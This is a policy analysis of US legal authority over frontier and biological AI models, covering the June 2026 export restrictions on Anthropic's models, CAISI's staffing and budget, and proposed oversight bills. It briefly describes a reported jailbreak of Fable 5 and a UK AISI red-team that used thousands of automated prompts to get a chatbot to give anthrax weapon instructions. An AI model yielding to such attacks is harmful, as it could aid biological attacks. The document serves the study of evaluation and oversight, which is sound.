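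The bureau can also act without changing the public list, by sending a company an "is informed" letter that requires a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce does not publish these letters and has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect immediately, without public comment.

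The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct companies to put government orders first and require them to supply information about industries that matter to national defence. Congress has to renew most of it periodically. President Biden used the power to require information in 2023 to make companies report on the training and safety testing of large AI models. The general threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences it was 10²³. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per unit of data. Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, would have needed 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²), or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, some 20 times the biological threshold.

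President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A later president could try to restore the reporting duty without a new law, although critics said Biden's order had stretched the Act, which was meant for industrial mobilisation. The Act is better suited to obtaining information than to forbidding a release. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site relaying a Reuters report, Trump declined in June 2026 to rule out using the Act against Anthropic but doubted he would need to.

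CAISI has no comparable power. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or block a release if a test goes badly. Its predecessor signed the first such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* recommends that Congress empower a body such as CAISI to set testing standards.

### The order and the export controls of June 2026

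On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that invited developers to submit new models for government review. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the review could begin up to 30 days before a developer gave the model to its "trusted partners". The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop a classified process for deciding which models qualified and testing them. Participation was voluntary, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the government could threaten export controls against companies that did not cooperate.

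Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, a week later. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says it had worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others to attack the model's safeguards before the release. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that, according to a person close to Anthropic, the government had approved the release.

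Then Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On the evening of 12 June, the company received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

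The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge between these accounts.

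More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. Four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the legal and factual basis for the letter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed roughly 100 approved companies, federal agencies and national laboratories to have access to Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak and begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Its notice *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned on 1 July.

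OpenAI went through something similar without receiving a letter. In late June, at the White House's request, it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of organisations that the government had vetted. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI had not planned to restrict the release. After what had happened to Anthropic, the request was probably hard to refuse, so in practice the government could influence releases beyond its clear legal powers.

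### Whether the Commerce Department had the legal power

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

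The main objection is that using a model over the internet is not an export, because the user receives answers to prompts but not the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department took this view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a bill only to settle doubt about what the law already covers.

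Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best reply, which is that a foreign laboratory could train an imitation of a model by asking it enough questions, so giving access would amount to handing over the technology. But the regulations exclude machine-readable software from the deemed-export rule, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing that software a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of imitation should make giving access to a model one.

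Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal authority plausible. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so some of a model's answers might qualify. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop. A ban on all foreign access would then make sense only as a precaution, if the filters meant to stop dangerous answers did not work. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters worked.

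The letter's scope also went beyond its stated reason, since a risk involving military intelligence in a few countries does not obviously justify restricting a Canadian programmer. The members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before officials identify a technology for control. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

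Taken together, the objections seem stronger than the defence, at least for ordinary use over the internet. The department withdrew the order a week after Legion sued to have it struck down, but the withdrawal settled none of these objections. Lutnick did not concede the legal point, and he warned that the department could reconsider if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

### A cyber concern, with no stated biological ground

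The letter's stated reason was the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. According to both Anthropic and Sacks, the underlying concern was the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. None of the published accounts of the letter mentions biology. The government did not cite Anthropic's finding, reported in its system card three days before the letter arrived, that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups with chemical or biological weapons.

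The executive order had a similar focus. Axios describes it as a cybersecurity order that calls for a formal process to assess models' cyber capabilities. A model that is unremarkable at hacking but unusually helpful to someone growing a virus might therefore go through the review without anyone testing its biological capabilities.

The department could try to issue an "is informed" letter on biological grounds. Just Security notes that the law allows these letters for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, which include biological weapons. The regulations also control technology for producing many dangerous pathogens, so by Rozenshtein's reasoning a model's instructions for growing one might need a licence. But the regulations exempt information that is already public, and much of the biological information a language model can provide is public. The department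 would also have to show, as it did in June, that access to a model is an export.

### The September accord and later executive action

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to an Associated Press report that month, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It gave federal agencies no new powers. It might still make useful information available if the auditors examine biological risks and the companies share the findings.

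Gizmodo's October article *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* reported that the president had chosen Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The title does not give him legal authority over companies, which has to come from a statute. The November policy on screening DNA orders has more force, but it works through conditions on federal funding.

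### If a company releases a general-purpose model

If government biologists suspected that a chatbot a company planned to release to the public could help a novice produce a dangerous virus, no federal law would require the company to give the government its test results. CAISI and the agencies named in the June order could ask for them. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file reports on their business practices, but its job is to protect consumers and competition. A president could also use the Defense Production Act to demand test results, as Biden did.

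The government would probably use an "is informed" letter again to stop the release. If the company could not separate foreign users from American ones, the letter might amount to a complete ban. A company might obey even if it expected to win in court. Export control is still a poor tool against a biological threat inside the country, because a company that could verify nationality would be free to keep serving Americans, including any who meant harm.

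### If a university publishes an open-weight genome model

If a university team with a federal grant wants to publish a genome model for anyone to download, the July policy requires the university to check the project against the definitions. Training a model does not involve a biological agent, so the project would normally pass. The funding agency could object if a listed foreign institution had done part of the work. The policy does not address whether people in a country of concern may download the finished model.

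Rozenshtein calls a model's parameters the "cleanest fit" for export controls, since they are the technology itself and publishing them would send them abroad. But the regulations exempt software that is widely available to the public, as Harvard Law Review points out, so the Commerce Department could do little to control the model once the university had published it. The department would have to act before publication, and the university has no general duty to notify it. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding a Biden-era rule that had put some model parameters on the export control list.

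The most practical option is for the funding agency to require, as a condition of the grant, that the team test the model for dangerous abilities or restrict access to it. This would work only for publicly funded projects, and only if the agency thought of it early enough. According to the index of biological AI tools that Chan and colleagues cite, almost as many tools came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, so agencies would need a standard condition rather than relying on spotting each risky project. If a foundation or a company paid for the model, no agency could easily demand information about it or stop its publication.

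### If a privately funded laboratory builds an AI-designed agent

In the last case, a laboratory uses an AI model to design a virus that might spread more easily among people, then builds it with private money. If the virus is a modified version of a listed agent, the Select Agent Program applies in full. Inspectors can demand records and enter the laboratory, and possessing the virus without registration is a crime.

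If the virus is not on the list, the rules depend on whether the institution receives federal funding. A university that receives federal life sciences funding must report the project to its main funding agency once a year. The agency can cut off grants if the university fails to report, but the July policy does not prohibit the research if it is privately funded. A company that takes no federal money does not have to report the project. It also does not have to buy its DNA from a certified supplier, because the November screening policy binds only recipients of federal funding.

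Prosecutors could still act if they had evidence that the laboratory was making a weapon, or held an agent that no peaceful purpose could justify. A company doing reckless but sincere vaccine research would probably commit neither offence. According to a footnote in the July policy, an interagency group will explore regulations or legislation to cover privately funded work. Until such rules take effect, a company could lawfully carry out an experiment that the government considers too dangerous to fund.

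## Whether government evaluators have the staff, money and access they need

Before officials can use any of these powers sensibly, someone in government has to find out what a model can do, which in the United States is CAISI's job. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, yet it played only a small role in the department's decision to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have run its own tests days before Anthropic switched the models off, and that the results had little influence. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the outcome among themselves.

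CAISI had no authority to make anyone act on its findings. Whether it could have produced reliable findings is a separate question, and is harder to answer for biology than for hacking. That depends on seven things that outsiders can at least partly check: the evaluator's biologists and machine-learning staff, budget, computing power, access to unreleased models, knowledge of classified threats, access to a laboratory, and independence from developers and politicians.

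### CAISI's changing mission

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus to national security risks and foreign AI systems. A month later, President Trump's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks, from security research to analysis of global competition, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

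CAISI has kept working on biology through these changes but has not made it a priority. In December 2025 NIST was looking for biosecurity experts and for computational and structural biologists to work at CAISI. *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, a page on the unofficial reference site Longterm Wiki, lists a chemistry and biology team among CAISI's six technical teams in April 2026. But the five focus areas that NIST (2026) presented to its advisory committee in March 2026 were about spreading American AI, competing with China and keeping American systems secure, and none of them mentioned biology.

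NIST describes CAISI's biological work as evaluating "computational" capabilities, such as predicting and designing molecules. These evaluations are useful for assessing biological AI models, but they would not settle how much a chatbot helps someone do laboratory work, which is the biggest gap in the evidence.

### What CAISI's budget can buy

Congress's fiscal 2026 spending package gave NIST at least $55 million for AI, of which up to $10 million could go to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its 2026 budget to about $15 million.

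The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, and $84 million to carry out all its tasks in the Action Plan. IFP assumes a typical salary of $195,200, or about $350,000 per person including benefits and overheads.

At that rate, $10 million would employ about 28 people if CAISI bought nothing else. CAISI doesn't appear to publish a head count, but Transformer reports that the UK AI Security Institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, and The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts the institute's staff at roughly 100. CAISI therefore probably has about 30 people for its seventeen tasks, and only some of them can be biologists.

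IFP's ratios imply that the $84 million version would have around 185 people and spend nearly $6 million a year on computing. How much computing an evaluator needs depends on what it tests. When CAISI tests a closed model over the internet, the developer's machines do most of the computing. Testing an open biological model requires more from the evaluator, which has to supply the computers, including those for any further training. CAISI's current spending on computing is not public.

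Gates and Szakal (2026) report in *NIST Budget Update* that the administration requested $28.0 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, up from $11.0 million, partly for work on chemical and biological threats. IFP puts the request at $27 million. Either amount would roughly pay for IFP's limited version. But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House's version would cut them slightly further. CAISI would grow while NIST shrank, which would give other programmes good reason to compete for its money.

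Congress had still not decided the figure when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its spending bills on 12 November, and its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. Around the same time, Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House* reported a senior Democrat's warning that Congress had yet to agree even on overall totals, with a shutdown deadline approaching. When Congress misses its deadlines, agencies usually run on stopgap funding at about the previous year's level, which makes it hard to hire for a new programme.

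A House bill to write CAISI into law would allow it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said at a July hearing that it needed closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

### What the national laboratories and other agencies add

CAISI can draw on expertise from across the government through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs and its predecessor set up in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. They are supposed to develop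 new tests together, attack models as an adversary would and write joint risk assessments.

The taskforce could supply two of the things that CAISI most obviously lacks, classified knowledge and laboratory capacity. A tester who knows where real weapons programmes have failed can check whether a model helps at those points, instead of guessing from the published literature. Several of the national laboratories, which are large government research centres, have biologists, working laboratories and supercomputers on the same site. In 2024 OpenAI and one of them, Los Alamos, announced a study of whether an AI model could help people with hands-on laboratory tasks. IFP expects that CAISI would develop its biological tests jointly with the Energy Department or Homeland Security in any case.

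But borrowed staff have other duties and answer to their own agencies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture, which run the Select Agent Program, were not founding members of the taskforce, though they may have joined since. No biological assessment by the taskforce appears to be public, so outsiders can confirm that the government has the expertise but not that anyone has used it to assess a particular model.

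### What CAISI has published on biology

The clearest public examples of the US AI Safety Institute's biological testing date from before it was renamed. In November and December 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both evaluations included biology, but they tested the models alone on sets of questions and tasks and did not measure what a person could do with a model's help.

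CAISI seems to have published nothing comparable on biology under its own name, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing assessments of models. Transformer points out that the documents accompanying GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found weaknesses and reported them privately, but without published findings, Congress has little basis for deciding whether a larger budget would buy better evaluations.

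### CAISI's independence

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months, and CyberScoop reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as acting head of CAISI.

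In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*).

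Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI influence and money. The events of June support them, since most of the people who decided about Fable and Mythos were in or near the White House. Both could be right. CAISI currently can't publish its findings, so nobody outside government would know if officials had weakened one. If it could publish them, outsiders could compare them with what the president did, and a close relationship would be less of a problem.

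CAISI is also not fully independent of developers. NIST describes it as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, and the main purpose of the Commerce Department, which houses both, is to promote economic growth. Companies will cooperate more with an evaluator they regard as a helpful partner, but that evaluator may find it awkward to tell them a product is unsafe.

### The UK AI Security Institute

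Rishi Sunak's government founded the British institute in 2023, and it is now the best-funded body of its kind. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, or $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times uses. Comparisons with CAISI vary because news outlets use different figures for CAISI's budget. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress, which makes CAISI's budget about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer includes the loan and finds that the British budget is almost six times as large as CAISI's.

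The staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. A New York Times reporter watched four of them test whether a chatbot's safeguards would stop it from explaining how to make an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused their direct requests. They then used their own program to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with step-by-step instructions. The newspaper withheld the chatbot's name.

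The test showed that a skilled team could defeat that system's safeguards, but not that the instructions would work or that a novice could have followed them. The institute examines those questions with other methods, such as its study of non-experts writing virology protocols and its laboratory checks. An evaluator of biological risk needs to be able to attack safeguards, measure what users gain and check the results in a laboratory. CAISI has publicly shown much less of this ability.

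The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. It has no more legal power than CAISI to demand such access. It is a directorate of the science and technology ministry, so it is not formally independent, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister. It differs from CAISI in that it still publishes its research and officials elsewhere in government appear to use that research, though a future minister could end both practices.

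### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, set up its AI Office in 2024 to apply the AI Act. It announced that the Office would employ more than 140 people, but that total included lawyers, economists and administrative assistants as well as technical specialists, so it is a poor guide to how many people could test a model's knowledge of virology.

The Office has sought some of the expertise from outside contractors. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total to help it assess the risks of advanced models, including one contract covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Contracting is a reasonable way to get specialists quickly if the Office employs enough scientists to judge their work. But the Office and the developers could end up hiring the same few firms.

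Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses, which gives the Office one clear advantage. But the Act applies mainly to models on the European market, so this power does not guarantee a test before release. The Office appears not to have published a biological evaluation of its own.

| What an evaluator needs | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
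|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Probably about 30 (2026 estimate); number of biologists not public | About 100 (2026) | More than 140 planned (2024), many of them not technical |
| Budget | About $15 million, including a loan (fiscal 2026) | About £66 million a year (2026) | No separate figure for model testing; about €9 million for outside help (2025) |
| Computing power | Not public (2026) | Priority use of national AI supercomputers (promised in 2023) | Not public (2026) |
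| Unreleased models | Voluntary agreements (since 2024) | Voluntary access, including to Mythos (April 2026) | Legal power to demand access, mainly once a model is on the market (since August 2026) |
| Classified knowledge | Through TRAINS and intelligence agencies (since 2024) | Through British security agencies (2026) | Depends largely on member states (2026) |
| Laboratory capacity | Through the national laboratories (since 2024) | Has used laboratory studies (2025) | None known (2026) |
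| Independence | Informal reporting to the White House (November 2026); no published model assessments since June 2026 | Part of a ministry; publishes research (2026) | Part of the Commission (since 2024) |

The British institute leads on most rows of the table, but the United States could draw on more resources if the agencies in TRAINS chose to commit them. The EU has the strongest right to access models but has shown the least ability to evaluate them.

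### When developers can end the agreements

A developer that gives an evaluator access voluntarily can decide which version to hand over, whether to switch the safeguards off, and how long the access lasts. The 30 days in Trump's June executive order would be enough for benchmarks and some red-teaming, but not for a laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues, which takes months. A government evaluator could run such a trial before release only if the developer agreed to wait.

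An evaluator that might lose access to a company's next model if it publishes a harsh report has a reason to share its worst findings only in private. A company that expects a bad result can also decline to take part, so government evaluators may not see the models that most need testing.

The British record is some evidence against this worry. The institute publishes much of its work, including unflattering results, yet companies keep giving it access. They benefit because the institute's taxpayer-funded experts find weaknesses that the companies can fix. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. But fixing a safeguard costs a company little compared with delaying a product, and the arrangement has not yet been tested by a finding that would cost a developer months of sales.

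Agreements also do not cover developers who never sign one. The companies known to have had testing agreements with CAISI are all large: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. None of the five agreements is known to cover specialised biological models, many of which come from universities. CAISI can download an open model without permission, but only once the model is available to the public.

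### Whether government can recruit the people it needs

Kratsios told the July hearing that government struggles to hire people who can test AI models because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants experts to serve "tours of duty" for a limited time and then leave.

Pay constrains hiring. IFP bases its estimate on the top salary of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and says senior researchers would have to earn more, under special hiring rules that NIST already has. Yet both governments have hired impressive people. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer describes CAISI's staff as among the strongest technical talent in Washington. Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's red team, went there from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

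These examples are all successful hires, and nobody publishes a list of the people who turned government down. A team of 30 can also rely on a few people with an unusual sense of public duty, while a team of 185 would probably need many who care more about pay. Still, the British institute has reached about 100 people, so it goes too far to say that government cannot recruit the people it needs. It is fairer to say that government can hire a good small team at current pay rates, and that nobody has tested whether it can hire a large one.

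Government evaluators have more difficulty hiring machine-learning engineers than biologists. The National Institutes of Health and the national laboratories already employ many biologists, and AI companies compete for far fewer biologists than engineers. For biological testing, getting those scientists released from their other work may be a bigger obstacle than salaries.

Tours of duty would help CAISI recruit engineers, but someone who expects to return to an AI company in two years may hesitate to offend it. CAISI would therefore need rules on which models such people could assess and where they could work afterwards. Short tours also depend on people believing that the job will last as long as promised. CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The White House removed one and the other left without a public explanation, so neither departure is evidence that pay was the problem.

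## Proposals for a government body with power over frontier models

CAISI can only advise, no matter how many people it hires. Several proposals would let a federal body demand information from frontier model developers, and some would let officials stop a release. The proposals differ mainly on whether a developer may release a model unless the government objects, or must go through a government process first.

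The idea predates the current bills. In December 2024 senators from both parties, including Mitt Romney and Jack Reed, proposed an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department to deal with extreme risks such as biological weapons. Their bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

### Duties under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed current proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and it was still in committee that September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Evo 2 was trained with roughly a fiftieth of that amount, and is probably too specialised to count as general-purpose.

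A developer's duties increase with its size, measured over the previous three years.

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any developer of a covered model | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also register, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, hire an outside auditor every year, and normally report every three months on risks from internal use |
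| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also hire a licensed independent verification organization |

Breaking these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day for each violation. The federal attorney general and any state attorney general who signed up to receive the reports could sue. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers in these areas.

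A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the detailed rules and receive the reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls this rulemaking power "narrow". It is too narrow in one respect, because the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally capable models with a third of the computing power, a model that now takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 7 × 10²⁵. The law would no longer cover that model, and officials could not change this without Congress.

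Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for leaving technical standards out of the law. That is an advantage in biology, where the best tests change quickly, but the under secretary would have a lot to work out. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the post in a single line, with no budget or special hiring powers. The main rules would be due within 180 days.

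An earlier draft, part of a broader Great American AI Act, relied on CAISI instead. CAISI's director would have received the incident reports and licensed the private evaluators, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft also authorised $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI pay experts above the ordinary federal scale, according to the LessWrong essay. The $100 million is more than the $84 million that IFP thinks CAISI needs for all its current tasks. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. Congress could still fund the new office separately, but the office would be writing its most important rules while hiring its first staff.

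### The commerce secretary's power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice. An order could cover only some users or uses, so the secretary could let vetted researchers keep access to a model while barring everyone else. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

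For a biological weapon, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model's contribution must be help that is not publicly available.

The condition about public availability could lead to disputes when a model has gathered published information and applied it to a user's specific problem. A company could argue that such help is publicly available, while the government would reply that advice tailored to a particular failed experiment is not. The bill is clearer about baselines. Its exception for public information applies only if people can get the information from something other than a foundation model, so a company probably could not defend a new model by showing that a rival's model already provides the same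 information.

The bill defines "imminent" as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which may also be a looser requirement than the word suggests. On one reading, the secretary could stop a model that would substantially help an attacker today, even if nobody was known to be planning an attack, because the risk would already be present. A court might read the definition more strictly.

No federal official, including the president, could use any other law to restrict a frontier model on the grounds that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, because the Commerce Department's stated reason was diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could try the same argument.

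An order is useful only if the company can carry it out. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes a separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their systems. Neither bill would make it possible to recall a model whose parameters people had already downloaded.

### Testing by the Energy Department

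Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It does not limit the programme to general-purpose systems, so a biological model above that threshold would also qualify.

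Developers would have to take part in the programme and give the department whatever it needed, which could include a model's code, training data and parameters. A developer that released a system without doing so would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would offer classified tests, including attacks by red teams as skilled as a sophisticated adversary, and give each developer a formal report. Within 360 days, it would also have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

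The bill sets no standard that a model must meet to pass, so a developer that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could apparently release the model anyway. But the bill also sets no deadline for the tests and does not define when a developer has finished participating, so the department might be able to hold up a release by never completing its work. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme because of its information demands and fines, and notes that it provides no new funding.

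The text does not mention biology, but its list of incidents to test for includes the risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist organisation or other adversary of the government will weaponise a system. That would justify testing for help with biological weapons. It applies less well to an accident, or to a lone attacker who has no quarrel with the government.

The strongest argument for the Energy Department is its staff. Its 17 national laboratories have more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, an earlier proposal. Few of them are biologists who could test a chatbot, but even a small fraction would far outnumber CAISI's staff. The department also has classified computing. The main drawback is that it would hold the parameters of the most valuable models in the country, which would make it an attractive target for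 spies.

### A biological trigger

The Belfer Center's August 2026 framework, *Deterrence by Resilience*, proposes that Congress impose binding duties on developers whose models cross thresholds for both computing power and abilities relevant to biological design, synthesis or dual-use research. Developers would have to test these models for biological and chemical misuse before release, keep the results and test again after major updates. They would also have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents quickly.

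Using both a computing-power threshold and a capability threshold makes sense if each serves a different purpose. A developer knows in advance how much computing power it will use, but can learn what a model can do only by testing it. Computing power could therefore determine which models a developer has to test, and the results could determine which models need stronger safeguards. If a model had to cross both thresholds before any duty applied, a small model with dangerous abilities would be exempt, and nobody would have to test it for them.

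CAISI or another federal body would set the testing standards. The Belfer Center wants Congress to give a central regulator the power to define which models the law covers, evaluate and red-team them, and review developers' internal governance and their arguments that a model is safe. Its list of essential powers does not include blocking a release, though binding regulations could add that power. The framework also offers rewards for compliance, such as tax credits, protection from some lawsuits and preference in government contracts. Unlike a fine alone, these would give a company a reason to do more than the minimum.

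### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic, a frontier developer, has also proposed giving governments the power to stop model releases. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026)*, published on 10 June, makes recommendations to governments, and the company says it is more confident about some parts than others. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a progression from transparency and independent evaluation to legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous releases. Two days after Anthropic published the framework, the government restricted the company's models without any such law.

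According to Quartz (2026), the proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. Its computing threshold is a tenth of the one in either bill. Developers would have to address the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development.

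Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in rules that its rivals would also have to follow. Its own record also supports such rules, because a company cannot drop a legal duty as it can a voluntary commitment. The Belfer Center notes that in early 2026 Anthropic weakened its voluntary safety policy, replacing commitments to pause with reporting and plans for reducing risk.

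The two bills and the Belfer framework compare as follows.

| Feature | FRONTIER Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Belfer Center framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger developers | 10²⁶ operations | Computing power and biological capability, at levels still to be set |
| Information owed | Model reports, risk plans, audits and incident reports | On request, code, training data, parameters and other details | Results of biological and chemical tests, safety plans and incident reports |
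| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Energy secretary runs the tests; nobody has a clear power to reject a model | CAISI or another federal regulator |
| Deadline | No advance review; emergency orders expire after 45 or 90 days | None for completing a test | Tests before release; review times left to the law or regulations |
| Appeal | Hearing, then federal court after a final order | No special procedure | Would depend on the statute |
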